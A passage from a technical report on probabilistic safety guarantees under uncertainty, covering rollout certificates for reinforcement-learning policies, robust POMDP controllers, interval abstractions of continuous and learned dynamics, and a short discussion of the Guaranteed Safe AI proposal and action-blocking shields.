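Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, do not use the interval model. They run the policy $m$ times in each sampled environment, count the successes, and compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound on the policy's success probability there. They then count the environments whose bound is below the required level and use that count to calculate what fraction of all environments meets the level. The policy can be a neural network, the states can be continuous, and the environments can have different goals.

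The comparison with the earlier method uses a grid on which an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges. The slip probability varies across environments, between 0.2 and 0.3 on the left bridge and between 0 and 0.2 on the right. The main grid experiment used 200 environments with 1,000 runs each. For the same number of environments and runs, the new certificates were consistently tighter than those from interval MDPs. On a larger grid, the new certificates stayed about as close to the true curve as before, but the interval certificates became much looser because that method has to divide its error probability among more transitions.

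The researchers also certified neural-network policies for two simulated walking robots and a navigation task, using 50 to 200 environments and 100 to 1,000 runs in each. Calculating a certificate from the completed runs took less than 0.02 seconds on average. For comparison, they estimated the true curves from ten million runs per benchmark, and every certificate stayed below them.

The theorem is more cautious than necessary. It splits the error probability over all possible numbers of valid bounds, so that the program can pick the best one afterwards. With 200 environments, 99% confidence and per-environment bounds that fail with probability 0.0001, it can certify a fraction of at most 92.8%, even if every environment passes. The shorter argument from the drone example gives 97.7% for the same data.

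For safety requirements, the rollout method needs a deadline or, as with the delivery robot, runs that end. It relies on a performance measure that can't get worse as a run continues, such as whether the robot has reached its goal. "No crash so far" can become false at any step, so a finite run gives no information about crashes after it ends. An interval MDP with known support can still bound the risk of a crash over an unlimited time. The rollout method also certifies only the policy that produced the runs, whereas an interval MDP can be reused for other policies.

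The certificate bounds the probability of sampling a new environment where the policy's average performance is poor. If a single failure in the next environment is unacceptable, engineers need the probability of failure over both the choice of environment and the run. The simplest valid test is to run the policy once in each of many independently sampled environments. If all of 299 such runs succeed, the probability of failure is at most 1% with 95% confidence. A thousand successful runs on one dry day would not establish this bound, because they all share the same weather.

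Both certificates assume that the environments in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues leave cases where the distributions differ to future work, but engineers can adjust the bound themselves if they can put a limit on the difference. For example, if no kind of environment is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, a risk bound of 1.5% becomes 15%.

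## Agents that cannot observe the full state

The earlier sections assumed that the controller always observes the system's exact state, even when the transition probabilities are unknown. Many real controllers have only sensor readings, which may be wrong or incomplete. For example, a robot's sensors may not show whether its brakes are worn or exactly where a pedestrian is standing.

### Beliefs and finite-state controllers

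A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. After each step, it observes $o$ with probability $Z(o\mid s')$, where $s'$ is the new state. Its policy may depend only on past actions and observations. The agent can summarize these in a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns a belief $b$ into

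$$b'(s')=\frac{Z(o\mid s')\sum_{s}P(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\sum_{t}Z(o\mid t)\sum_{s}P(s,a,t)\,b(s)} .$$

Suppose 10% of robots have worn brakes. In a braking test, worn brakes squeal with probability 0.8 and unworn ones with probability 0.2. If a robot's brakes squeal, the probability that they are worn rises from 10% to $0.08/(0.08+0.18)$, or 31%.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so a POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. However, there are infinitely many beliefs, and an optimal policy may need unlimited memory. Engineers therefore often use a finite-state controller, which has a finite set of memory nodes. At each step, it chooses an action and its next node based on its current node and the latest observation. A controller with one node has no memory, but adding a second node is enough to record whether the brakes have ever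 squealed.

### One history, many beliefs

A robust POMDP replaces exact transition probabilities with an uncertainty set. The set can also cover sensor errors, because including the latest sensor reading in the state turns uncertainty about the sensor into uncertainty about transitions.

Suppose 10% of cars have worn brakes, which squeal in a test with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, while good brakes squeal with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. After one squeal, the probability that a car's brakes are worn could be anywhere from 18% to 50%. After a squeal in a second test, the range is 31% to 90%. The second squeal strengthens the evidence that the brakes are worn, but it also widens the range of possible beliefs.

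Robust value iteration does not carry over directly from robust MDPs to robust POMDPs. In a robust MDP, nature picks the worst distribution for a step while the risks of the next states stay fixed. In a robust POMDP, nature's choice also affects how much the next observation reveals, and therefore what the agent can sensibly do afterwards. The agent doesn't see that choice, so it can't calculate its belief. Robust value iteration is still possible on a suitable model of beliefs, but only for small state spaces, as Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) note in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*.

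### Static and dynamic uncertainty give different values

When the agent observes the full state and the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, it usually makes no difference whether nature fixes the transition probabilities once or chooses them again at every step. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that it can make a difference when the agent can't fully observe the state. Their counterexample uses rewards, but dividing the rewards by 200 turns it into a safety problem.

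A robot sees a red or a green light, each with probability 0.5. Green means that the system is in state B. Red means that it is in state A with probability 0.9 and in B with probability 0.1. The system then makes another transition, which the robot cannot see:

- From A, it moves with probability $p$ to a state where action $a$ is safe, and otherwise to one where action $b$ is safe half the time.
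- From B, it moves with probability $q$ to a state where $b$ is safe, and otherwise to one where $a$ is safe half the time.

In each of these states, the other action always causes a crash. Both $p$ and $q$ lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and each affects only one state-action pair, so the set is (s,a)-rectangular.

Suppose the robot picks $a$ with probability 1/3 after red and 0.7 after green. Its probability of staying safe is then

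$$0.317+0.05\,q\ \text{ after red},\qquad 0.35-0.05\,q\ \text{ after green}.$$

Under static uncertainty, $q$ is the same in both cases, so the effects cancel and the robot is safe with probability 1/3 for every $p$ and $q$. No policy guarantees more, because nature can hold every policy to 1/3 by setting $p=q=1/3$. A dynamic nature that has seen the light can instead pick $q=0.1$ after red and $q=0.9$ after green, which lowers the probability to 0.313. The robot's best response is to pick $a$ with probability 2/3 after green, which removes the effect of $q$ there and guarantees 0.3275. The lowest worst-case risk is therefore 66.7% under static uncertainty and 67.25% under dynamic uncertainty. (In the original rewards, the values are 66⅔ and 65½.)

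The gap is small because red rarely means B. If red were equally likely to mean A or B, the static figure would remain 66.7%, but the dynamic figure would rise to 69.6%.

With full observation, the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the system got there, so nature gains nothing by varying its choice. Here the robot acts on a remembered color, and nature can adapt $q$ to that memory. The static and dynamic worst cases still agree for a controller with one memory node if the set is (s,a)-rectangular and there is no deadline, because such a controller is a memoryless policy on the states. The same holds for a larger controller if the state always determines the controller's memory node. Otherwise, the dynamic worst case is still an upper bound on the static one.

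Bovy and colleagues also describe intermediate cases, which they call partial stickiness. In one example, a city tries out different positions for monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones, then fixes them after a drone has entered a zone. Nature can vary the detection probability only until then. It can also matter whether nature sees the agent's latest action, as it did for s-rectangular sets under full observation.

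These assumptions are often implicit in published algorithms. Bovy and colleagues classified six methods, four as using dynamic uncertainty and two as using static uncertainty. One of the four, by Saghafian (2018), defines its problem with a fixed unknown model but solves the dynamic version. Bovy and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of steps, an optimal policy exists and it makes no difference whether the agent or nature commits to a strategy first. They left open whether this holds for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

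### What no algorithm can decide

*Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) determines how hard many of these problems are. It proves that robust POMDPs are equivalent to partially observable stochastic games, in which two players with limited information take turns. The proof covers dynamic uncertainty and (s,a)-rectangular sets whose finitely many corners are all listed in the input.

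Turning a robust POMDP into a game is straightforward. Nature can pick corners of its sets, as in the games for interval MDPs, and can produce any distribution in a set by randomizing over the corners. Turning a game into a robust POMDP is harder because a player in the game may receive an observation just before moving, whereas nature in a robust POMDP responds to the agent's action immediately. Latha and colleagues insert an extra state before each of nature's moves. The agent has only one useful action in that state, and nature receives its observation before it has to choose.

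The equivalence lets them carry over known results about games:

| Question, with no deadline | Robust MDP | Robust POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy avoid unsafe states with probability 1? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can the unsafe probability be kept below a given threshold? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |
| Can a policy reach a goal with probability 1? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete if nature sees the state, otherwise open |
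| Can policies reach a goal with probability as close to 1 as desired? | Linear time | Undecidable |

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly for every model. Planning over an unlimited horizon is undecidable even for ordinary POMDPs, so the uncertainty set is not the cause. Avoiding unsafe states with probability 1 is easier because the agent only needs to know which states are possible, not how likely they are. A model with $n$ states has at most $2^n$ sets of possible states, so the search is finite, but it can take exponential time. The linear running times for robust MDPs are linear in the number of listed corners of the uncertainty set, and an interval set can have exponentially many corners.

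A deadline makes the problem decidable because it leaves only finitely many histories to consider, although their number can grow exponentially with the deadline. Even without one, an engineer can find some controller and prove that it is safe enough.

### Checking a given controller

Once the controller is fixed, the agent has no decisions left to make. Its memory node $n$ and the system's state $s$ together form the state of a robust Markov chain. If $o$ is the observation in state $s$, the chain moves from $(s,n)$ to $(s',n')$ with probability

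$$\eta(n'\mid n,o)\sum_a \delta(a\mid n,o)\,P(s,a,s'),$$

where $\delta$ gives the controller's action probabilities and $\eta$ the probabilities of its next memory node. The transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ range over their intervals, so robust value iteration gives an upper bound on the unsafe probability. The controller can't see the state, but the program that checks it can use the whole model.

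Galesloot and colleagues prove that this bound is conservative if nature's choices cannot depend on the controller's memory. The chain contains a separate copy of each state for every memory node, so nature can pick different probabilities in each copy. In the example with the lights, the policy that picks $a$ with probability 0.7 after green has a static risk of 66.7%. The check gives 68.7% because it uses one value of $q$ after red and another after green.

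### Searching for a good controller

Suilen, Jansen and colleagues published a method based on convex optimization in 2020, and Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues published another in 2021. In both, the user first fixes the number of memory nodes and how the controller moves between them. Even then, finding the best action probabilities is a non-convex problem. The 2021 method, sequential convex programming, solves a series of convex approximations, as in the search for good parameter values. It can stop at a local optimum, and adding memory increases the number of variables.

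Galesloot and colleagues let a neural network determine the memory structure instead. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick one POMDP from the uncertainty set and compute an approximately optimal policy for it.
2. Train a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, to imitate that policy on simulated histories.
3. Group the network's internal states into a small number of clusters, which become the memory nodes of a controller.
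4. Check the controller as a robust Markov chain, then use a linear program to find a POMDP in the set that is bad for this controller. That POMDP becomes the input to the next round.

The linear program chooses one distribution for each state-action pair, regardless of the controller's memory node. This makes the new POMDP a plausible fixed environment, but not necessarily the worst one. A new round can make the controller worse, so the algorithm keeps the controller with the best guarantee across all rounds.

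They compared their algorithm with sequential convex programming on four benchmarks, where the aim was to minimize the worst-case expected cost. In Aircraft, a plane has to avoid an intruder. The probability that the pilot responds and the probability that the intruder changes direction both lie between 0.6 and 0.8. In Evade and two other grid worlds, a move has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 of carrying the agent several cells instead of one.

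| Worst-case expected cost | Aircraft | Evade |
|---|---|---|
| Convex programming, 3 memory nodes | 116.03 | 37.97 |
| Convex programming, 9 memory nodes | 116.58 | 39.78 |
| Recurrent network, median of 20 runs | 103.30 | 37.61 |
| Recurrent network, best of 20 runs | 102.03 | 36.65 |
| Lower limit, from a controller that sees the state | 94.24 | 31.19 |

As the last row shows, no controller for Aircraft can guarantee a cost below 94.24, so the median result is within 10% of the optimum. On a third benchmark, Intercept, convex programming with three nodes did better than the network. Success there depends on gathering information, but the network imitated policies that assumed the state would become visible after one step. Training on worst-case models did not always help, since some networks trained without them did better in Evade.

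### One controller for a list of environments

If the uncertainty set is a finite list of POMDPs, one of which is the true environment, the uncertainty is static and nature can't adapt to the controller's memory. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko et al., 2025) calls this a hidden-model POMDP. Its algorithm finds the environment where the current controller does worst, adjusts the controller's probabilities to improve performance there, and repeats. Improving performance in one environment can worsen it in another, so the algorithm returns the best controller it found before time ran out.

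In one example, an agent has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It can tell whether the obstacle is in its own row, but it can't see its own position, and wind sometimes pushes it south. Three controllers, each optimized for one obstacle position, did well in their own environments, but each hit the obstacle at least once on average in another. A controller with two memory nodes, trained on the worst cases, hit it with a probability of at most 2% in all three environments.

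Checking environments one by one becomes impractical when many features can vary independently, so the algorithm uses similarities between environments to find the worst one. It handled sets of more than 100,000 environments, and its controllers were more robust than those of several baseline methods, including in environments not used in training. However, the guarantee covers only environments in the specified set.

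None of these searches can prove that a better controller doesn't exist. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Macák et al., 2025) presents a method that can, for finite sets of policies and environments. A logic solver fixes some of the policy's choices, and a model checker computes the best result possible if the remaining choices may differ from state to state. If even that result misses the requirement, the solver rules out every policy with those fixed choices. It continues until it finds a policy that meets the requirement in every environment or has ruled them all out. The policies must have a fixed size and make no random choices, so a negative answer doesn't exclude a larger or randomized controller.

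A safety guarantee depends more on the final check of the controller than on the search that produced it. The check by Galesloot and colleagues certifies a controller against every model in an interval set, and it also works for controllers found by convex optimization or written by hand. The policy-gradient and solver-based methods certify their controllers against every environment on a list. These guarantees are about the model, so they carry a statistical confidence level only if the uncertainty set has one.

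### How much sensor error a controller can tolerate

Engineers often don't know how wrong their sensor model might be. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates the largest deviation in the observation probabilities at which a fixed controller still meets its requirement.

Suppose a robot stops at a crossing whenever its sensor detects a pedestrian. A pedestrian is present 10% of the time, the sensor misses 2% of pedestrians, and every miss causes a collision. Over ten crossings, the risk is 2.0%. If the requirement is at most 5%, the sensor may miss up to 5.1% of pedestrians, so the 2% estimate can be too low by up to 3.1 percentage points. Engineers can then ask whether dirt or a damaged lens could raise the miss rate by more than that.

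The worst-case result never improves as the permitted deviation grows, so a program can use bisection to find the largest deviation the controller can tolerate. It picks a deviation, computes the worst case, and tries a larger deviation if the controller meets the requirement or a smaller one if it doesn't. The largest deviation that has passed is a valid answer even if the program stops early.

The time each check takes depends on whether the sensor error is static, meaning fixed for each state and action. If it is static, the method uses parameter lifting and can take exponential time. If the error may depend on the history, Kraske and colleagues prove that it is enough to let it differ between the controller's memory nodes. Each check is then a calculation on an interval Markov chain, and the whole method takes polynomial time. History-dependent errors can do at least as much harm as static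 ones, so the faster method never overstates the tolerance for static errors.

The method covers total rewards over a fixed number of steps, such as the risk of a crash before a deadline, and discounted rewards over an unlimited horizon. Kraske and colleagues applied it to models with tens of thousands of states. Their proofs assume exact value calculations, but their programs use close approximations, so a result very near the limit needs a separate check.

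### Monitors that estimate risk during operation

A runtime monitor watches a system's observations and raises an alarm when the estimated risk over the next few steps is too high. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues, 2026) bases such a monitor on an interval hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose states are hidden and whose transition probabilities lie in intervals. For each sequence of observations, the monitor reports the highest risk under any model within the intervals.

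In the brake example, suppose worn brakes always cause an accident within the monitor's horizon and good brakes never do. After one squeal, the monitor reports a risk of 50%, the upper end of the range of beliefs. The ordinary sorting algorithm can't find this value because the choice of transition probabilities also affects how likely the squeal was. Skurka and colleagues therefore make a copy of the model for each time step and convert the conditional probability into an ordinary reachability probability, which takes polynomial time. Since each copy has its own transitions, the chosen probabilities can differ between steps. This can raise the reported risk above that of any fixed model but can't lower it.

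Skurka and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than the expected risk given the observations under those probabilities. Their learning method doesn't guarantee that the intervals contain the true probabilities when data is finite, because it adapts the intervals from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, which have no finite-sample confidence level. The method also needs to know which transitions are possible, and it needs training runs in which the hidden states are visible, for example from a simulator.

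After each round of learning, a test measures how uncertain the monitor's estimates remain and directs further learning to the parts of the model where the monitor does poorly. In the experiments, these monitors were safer and more accurate than monitors trained on the same amount of data without a model. To get a guarantee with a stated confidence, engineers could build the intervals with the Clopper–Pearson method from a separate fixed dataset. If that makes the intervals wider, the monitor would raise more false alarms.

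## Continuous dynamics and learned world models

A drone's position and speed are real numbers, so it has infinitely many states, and no table of transition counts can cover them all. Engineers usually build a finite abstraction by dividing the state space into cells and treating each cell as one state of an interval MDP. They choose intervals wide enough to contain the transition probabilities from every point in the cell, then solve the model and translate its policy into a controller for the real system.

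### A pump in one dimension

Suppose a pump runs $x$ degrees above its normal temperature and fails at $x=8$. Each minute, cooling halves the excess and a random load adds $w$ degrees:

$$x'=f(x)+w,\qquad f(x)=0.5x,$$

where $w$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 6. A pump that starts at its normal temperature fails within two minutes with probability 1/36, or 2.8%.

For the abstraction, the interval from cell $q$ to cell $q'$ runs from the lowest to the highest probability of landing in $q'$ from any point in $q$. With two cells, 0 to 4 and 4 to 8, the probability of failing in the next minute is 0 at 4 degrees and almost 1/3 just below 8. The interval from the hotter cell to failure is therefore 0 to 1/3. Robust value iteration gives these bounds for two minutes:

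| Number of cells | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22.2% |
| 4 | 11.1% |
| 8 | 6.3% |
| 16 | 4.3% |
| 32 | 3.5% |

In this model, nature can in effect move the pump to the hottest point of its cell before every step. Smaller cells reduce how far nature can move it.

So far the engineers know both $f$ and the distribution of the load. If they have to estimate these, the intervals must also cover the error in each estimate. In the eight-cell model, a load above 5 causes failure from every point in the cell between 6 and 7 degrees, and a load above 4.5 does so from some points. To bound the probability of failure from this cell, engineers who have only 1,000 recorded loads count how many exceed each limit and add a Clopper–Pearson margin. Suppose they also know $f$ only from one noise-free observation, $f(6.5)=3.25$, and a guarantee that $f$ changes by at most one degree per degree. Then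 $f$ could be anywhere from 2.75 to 3.75 in this cell, and the two limits become 5.25 and 4.25.

| Errors covered | Interval for failure in the next minute |
|---|---|
| Cell size | 16.7% to 25.0% |
| Cell size and sampled noise | 14.4% to 27.8% |
| Cell size, sampled noise and unknown dynamics | 10.5% to 32.1% |

(The last two rows assume that the observed frequencies equal the true ones and use 95% confidence for this transition alone.) More recorded loads would narrow the statistical margin, but only smaller cells or better knowledge of $f$ would reduce the rest. Smaller cells also have a drawback when data are limited, because each cell needs its own margin and the worst case can combine many of these margins at once.

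### Turning the policy back into a controller

A policy for the abstraction is useful only if the real system can carry it out from every point in a cell. Badings and Abate (2025) state the condition for this in *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, for systems with both random noise and disturbances known only to lie in a set. For every action in the abstraction, the controller must have an input that, whatever the disturbance, gives probabilities for the next cell that the abstraction allows for that action. If this holds everywhere, the worst-case guarantee also holds for the real system.

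Badings and Abate treat the disturbance as dynamic even when it represents a fixed quantity such as a steering coefficient, because treating it as static would make the model partially observable and much harder to solve.

### Sampled noise and an uncertain mass

*Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) builds such an abstraction for linear systems. The noise must be independent and have the same distribution at every step, but the method needs only samples of it. Parameters such as a drone's mass must lie in a known convex set.

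Each action in the abstraction has a target region. An action is available in a cell if, ignoring noise and parameter error, some input moves every point of the cell into the target. The program then enlarges the target by the largest error that the unknown parameters could cause, and shifts the enlarged region by each noise sample. It computes the lower bound on the probability of moving to a cell from the fraction of shifted regions that lie entirely inside that cell, and the upper bound from the fraction that touch it. During operation, the controller looks up the action for its current cell and solves a small optimization problem to find the input.

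In one test, a drone with a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms had to reach a target position within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. The abstraction had 480 cells and used 20,000 noise samples, and the whole calculation took about three seconds. Badings and colleagues compared the guarantee for each starting cell with simulations. At the extreme masses, all the robust controllers met their guarantees, but 6% of the controllers designed for a mass of exactly one kilogram did not.

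### Unknown nonlinear dynamics

*Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the dynamics are linear and known. The method requires noise-free samples of $f$, for example from a simulator, and separate samples of the noise. It also requires a bound on the derivatives of $f$ or a Lipschitz constant, which bounds the distance between two outputs relative to the distance between their inputs. Given one sample, this bound shows that the same control input also works for all nearby states. The method divides each cell into small boxes and enables an action only if such samples cover every box.

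The table shows the guaranteed probability of reaching a goal from one fixed starting point without entering an unsafe region. The last column uses the older interval method from *Probabilities Are Not Enough*.

| System | Cells | Transitions | 1,000 noise samples | 10,000 noise samples | 10,000 samples, older intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 320 | 45,658 | 0.390 | 0.758 | 0.731 |
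| Oscillator | 1,600 | 952,036 | 0.139 | 0.466 | 0.423 |
| Car parking | 1,600 | 416,694 | 0.017 | 0.553 | 0.465 |

Using ten times as much data helped far more than switching to Clopper–Pearson intervals. Each abstraction took between 6 and 14 minutes to build and at most six seconds to solve.

Bahmani and colleagues explain that a Lipschitz bound can enlarge the set of reachable cells so much that the model includes transitions nobody has observed. These transitions have a lower probability bound of zero, which makes the interval MDP unstable. The argument that models learned from data are naturally stable therefore doesn't hold for such abstractions, and infinite-horizon temporal-logic requirements may need the more computationally demanding game.

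### Gaussian-process regression

Gaussian-process regression estimates an unknown function from noisy observations. At every point $x$ it supplies a prediction $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, which is small near the data. Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, use a theorem of the form

$$\Pr\big(|\mu(x)-f(x)|\le\beta\,\sigma(x)\text{ for every }x\big)\ge1-\delta .$$

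Some methods for learned dynamics divide the state space into cells, predict where each cell goes, and enlarge the predicted region by a bound on the error. Suppose the system has one state variable and the error bound fails with probability at most $\delta$. If the enlarged region lies inside a target cell, the transition to that cell has probability at least $1-\delta$. If the enlarged region misses the cell, the probability is at most $\delta$. If the predicted region crosses the cell's boundary even before it is enlarged, the probability interval is 0 to 1.

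These probabilities express confidence in what the data imply about a fixed function, because the noise affects only the measurements and the system itself moves deterministically. In the case studies with a fixed controller, each starting point therefore either meets the requirement or violates it. If the data are misleading, the system could fail on every run from a point with a lower bound of 95%.

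The constant $\beta$ depends on the function's norm, which measures roughly how sharply the function bends and oscillates. Skovbekk and colleagues give a formula for bounding this norm from the function's largest value, but it is wrong in general. With the kernel from their case studies, any function that drops from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.1 has a norm of at least 20, yet on an interval of that length the formula gives a bound of 1.003 if the function never exceeds 1 in size. Their proof compares two matrices entry by entry, which does not establish the required inequality. On a square with sides of length 4, like the one in their nonlinear example, the formula gives about 3,000 times the function's largest value. That may well be a valid bound for a smooth function, but a guarantee needs a norm bound from another source.

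In a two-dimensional linear example, the average transition interval learned from 100 observations was 48 times as wide as in an abstraction of the known system, and with 2,000 observations it was still 16 times as wide. A nonlinear example with 16,384 cells took 38 minutes, compared with 91 hours for the example of the same size in the preprint, *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022). According to the preprint, the abstraction can be used to verify a controller but not to design one, because a real controller would see only the noisy measurements.

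The largest test used a model of an aircraft with two position coordinates and a heading, along with 100,000 observations. Twelve rounds of splitting undecided cells took 35 hours and increased the number of cells from 280 to 309,092. The share of the state space with a definite answer rose from 39% to 76%.

### More dimensions

With 40 cells along each axis, a two-dimensional system has 1,600 cells, a four-dimensional one has 2.56 million, and a ten-dimensional one has about $10^{16}$. The number of possible transitions can grow with the square of the number of cells. Splitting only the undecided cells delays this growth but does not prevent it.

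Badings and colleagues studied a building with five rooms, whose temperatures and radiators make up ten state variables. Analysing even two rooms together exhausted the computer's memory, so they analysed each room separately and treated heat from its neighbours as a disturbance, limited by the largest allowed temperature difference of 5 °C. Computation then grows only in proportion to the number of rooms, and the finest partition, with 7,000 cells, took eight minutes. However, each room's controller has to handle the worst possible disturbance from neighbouring rooms at every step.

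A factored abstraction applies the idea of factored MDPs to cells by keeping all the joint cells but storing separate intervals for each coordinate. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, assume that each coordinate has independent noise and a known Lipschitz bound. In the four-dimensional example, one state-action pair then needs $4\times40=160$ intervals instead of up to 2.56 million. The method learns from ordinary noisy transitions and needs no separate noise samples. On five systems, the largest a four-dimensional robot, it used up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary interval abstraction and raised the guaranteed probability by up to 25 percentage points. Robust value iteration still has to calculate a value for every joint cell, and the number of cells still grows exponentially with dimension.

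Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, get tighter bounds from the same cells. In their example, the noise falls into one of five equally likely ranges. Noise in the fifth range always takes the system to one of two particular cells, so together these two have a probability of at least 1/5. Separate intervals lose this fact, since each cell's lower bound is 0, and nature can give both cells probability 0. A set-valued MDP keeps the connection. It first draws a noise range $c$ with its known probability and then lets nature choose among the cells reachable with noise in that range:

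$$x_{k+1}(s)=\min_a\sum_c \Pr(c)\,\max_{s'\text{ reachable from }s\text{ under }a,\,c}x_k(s').$$

Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for given partitions of the states and the noise, this model is at least as tight as any model that bounds the probabilities of cells or groups of cells using the same reachability calculation. It also needs no linear program.

### Neural world models

A neural world model is a network trained to predict what happens after each action. Skovbekk and colleagues note that their abstraction would work with other learning methods if sound error bounds are available. A low average error on test data is not such a bound. Suppose a vehicle's model is completely wrong about an icy bridge, which accounts for 100 of 100,000 test steps. If the model is perfect elsewhere, its average total variation error is 0.1%. But a new policy that always crosses the bridge could crash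 on every trip while the model predicts no crashes.

A guarantee therefore needs a bound for the states that the policy will visit. If the true system $f$ and the network $g$ have Lipschitz constants $L_f$ and $L_g$, one noise-free test at $x_i$ also limits the error nearby:

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\;\le\;|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|+(L_f+L_g)\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert .$$

An abstraction can treat this error as a disturbance. But placing a test within 0.05 of every point in a $d$-dimensional unit cube, measured along each axis, takes $10^d$ tests. Ten state variables require ten billion tests, and camera images have thousands of pixels.

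Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes*, measure the error along a policy's own runs instead. An encoder $\phi$ maps each real state to one of finitely many latent states, and a second network learns a transition function $\bar P$ between them. A program then runs the policy and averages

$$1-\bar P\big(\phi(s'),\text{ given }\phi(s)\text{ and }a\big)$$

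over the observed transitions. The expected value of this quantity is an upper bound on $L$, the average total variation error of the latent model. If the samples come independently from the policy's long-run distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence bound. The measure can be very loose for random systems, since even a perfect model of a fair coin scores 0.5.

For a discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state, the difference between the real and latent values, averaged over visited states, is at most $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, keeping this bound below one percentage point requires $L$ to be at most about 0.0001. For a single state that accounts for 1% of visits, the difference could be 100 times the bound. The follow-up paper *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) changes the training objective to target such errors more directly and makes training up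 to ten times faster.

Conformal prediction bounds the prediction error over a whole run and works with any network. Engineers run a fixed policy 999 times and record the largest prediction error in each run. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error exceeds the tenth-highest recorded value with probability at most 1%. This 1% averages over the test runs and the new run. If the engineers use the result to change the policy, they need new test runs, because the new policy may visit states where the network is less accurate.

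### Errors outside the confidence set

A confidence set contains the true transition function with the stated probability only if the true system is one of the models being considered. Dividing a continuous space into cells can break this condition. Suppose engineers use the two-cell model of the pump and count transitions between cells. All their test runs start at the normal temperature and last two minutes. Pumps that enter the hotter cell are then between 4 and 6 degrees, and 8.3% of them fail in the next minute. With more data, the confidence interval shrinks towards 8.3%, but a pump that starts at 7 degrees has a risk of 25%. The sequence of cells is not a Markov chain, because the risk depends on where in the cell the pump is. The abstractions above avoid this mistake by bounding the probability from every point in a cell.

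Omitting a variable, such as the weather in the robot example, causes the same problem, and smaller cells don't fix it. If one pump in twenty has a clogged filter and retains 80% of its excess heat each minute instead of 50%, its risk over two minutes is 13.6%, but a model that contains only the temperature converges to 3.3%. Engineers who know about the filter can add it to the state or include both cooling rates in the uncertainty set, but they can't detect the omission from the temperature intervals alone.

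The conditions may also change after the test. If the maximum load rises from 6 to 7 degrees per minute, the pump's risk rises from 2.8% to 12.8%. If engineers can bound the change in advance, they can widen the intervals to cover it, as they can when runs differ by a known Wasserstein distance.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), proposes basing the safety of advanced AI systems on guarantees of this kind. It calls for a world model that describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof or a quantitative bound. In this report, these correspond to the uncertainty set, the unsafe states with their permitted probability, and the algorithm that computes the worst case. Abate, who coauthored most of the abstraction methods above, also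 contributed to the proposal. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on this approach, under Dalrymple's direction.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof applies to a model, not the physical world. Dickson also argued that the threats of greatest concern are too complex to model well, and that nobody can measure the state of the world in the detail strong guarantees would require.

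The building example answers part of the objection about measurement. The controller for one room doesn't need to measure the temperatures next door, because its guarantee holds for every temperature in the allowed range. A world model can likewise leave out details if its uncertainty set covers every effect they could have. However, the set may then be so large that the bound is useless, and someone still has to justify the claim that it covers every effect. For the building, that claim rests on well-understood physics and a 5 °C limit, but it is much less clear what the equivalent limit would be for an AI system that writes software or persuades people.

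The experiments also show a large gap in scale. The November 2026 tests by Nazeri and colleagues required known Lipschitz bounds and independent noise in each coordinate even for a four-dimensional robot. Faster proof search would help the verifier, but it would not supply those assumptions or show that they are true.

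## Restricting an agent's actions with a learned model

Engineers can also use worst-case bounds to restrict an agent that is still learning its policy. A shield is a component that blocks any action incompatible with a safety requirement. The agent learns to earn reward using only the permitted actions. Because the guarantee comes from the shield, it holds even if the agent is a neural network that nobody can analyse.

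A classical shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state with certainty afterwards. It needs the graph of possible transitions but no probabilities. If most actions carry a small risk, such a shield blocks most of them, so researchers have developed shields that tolerate a stated risk.

### Limiting each action does not limit the total

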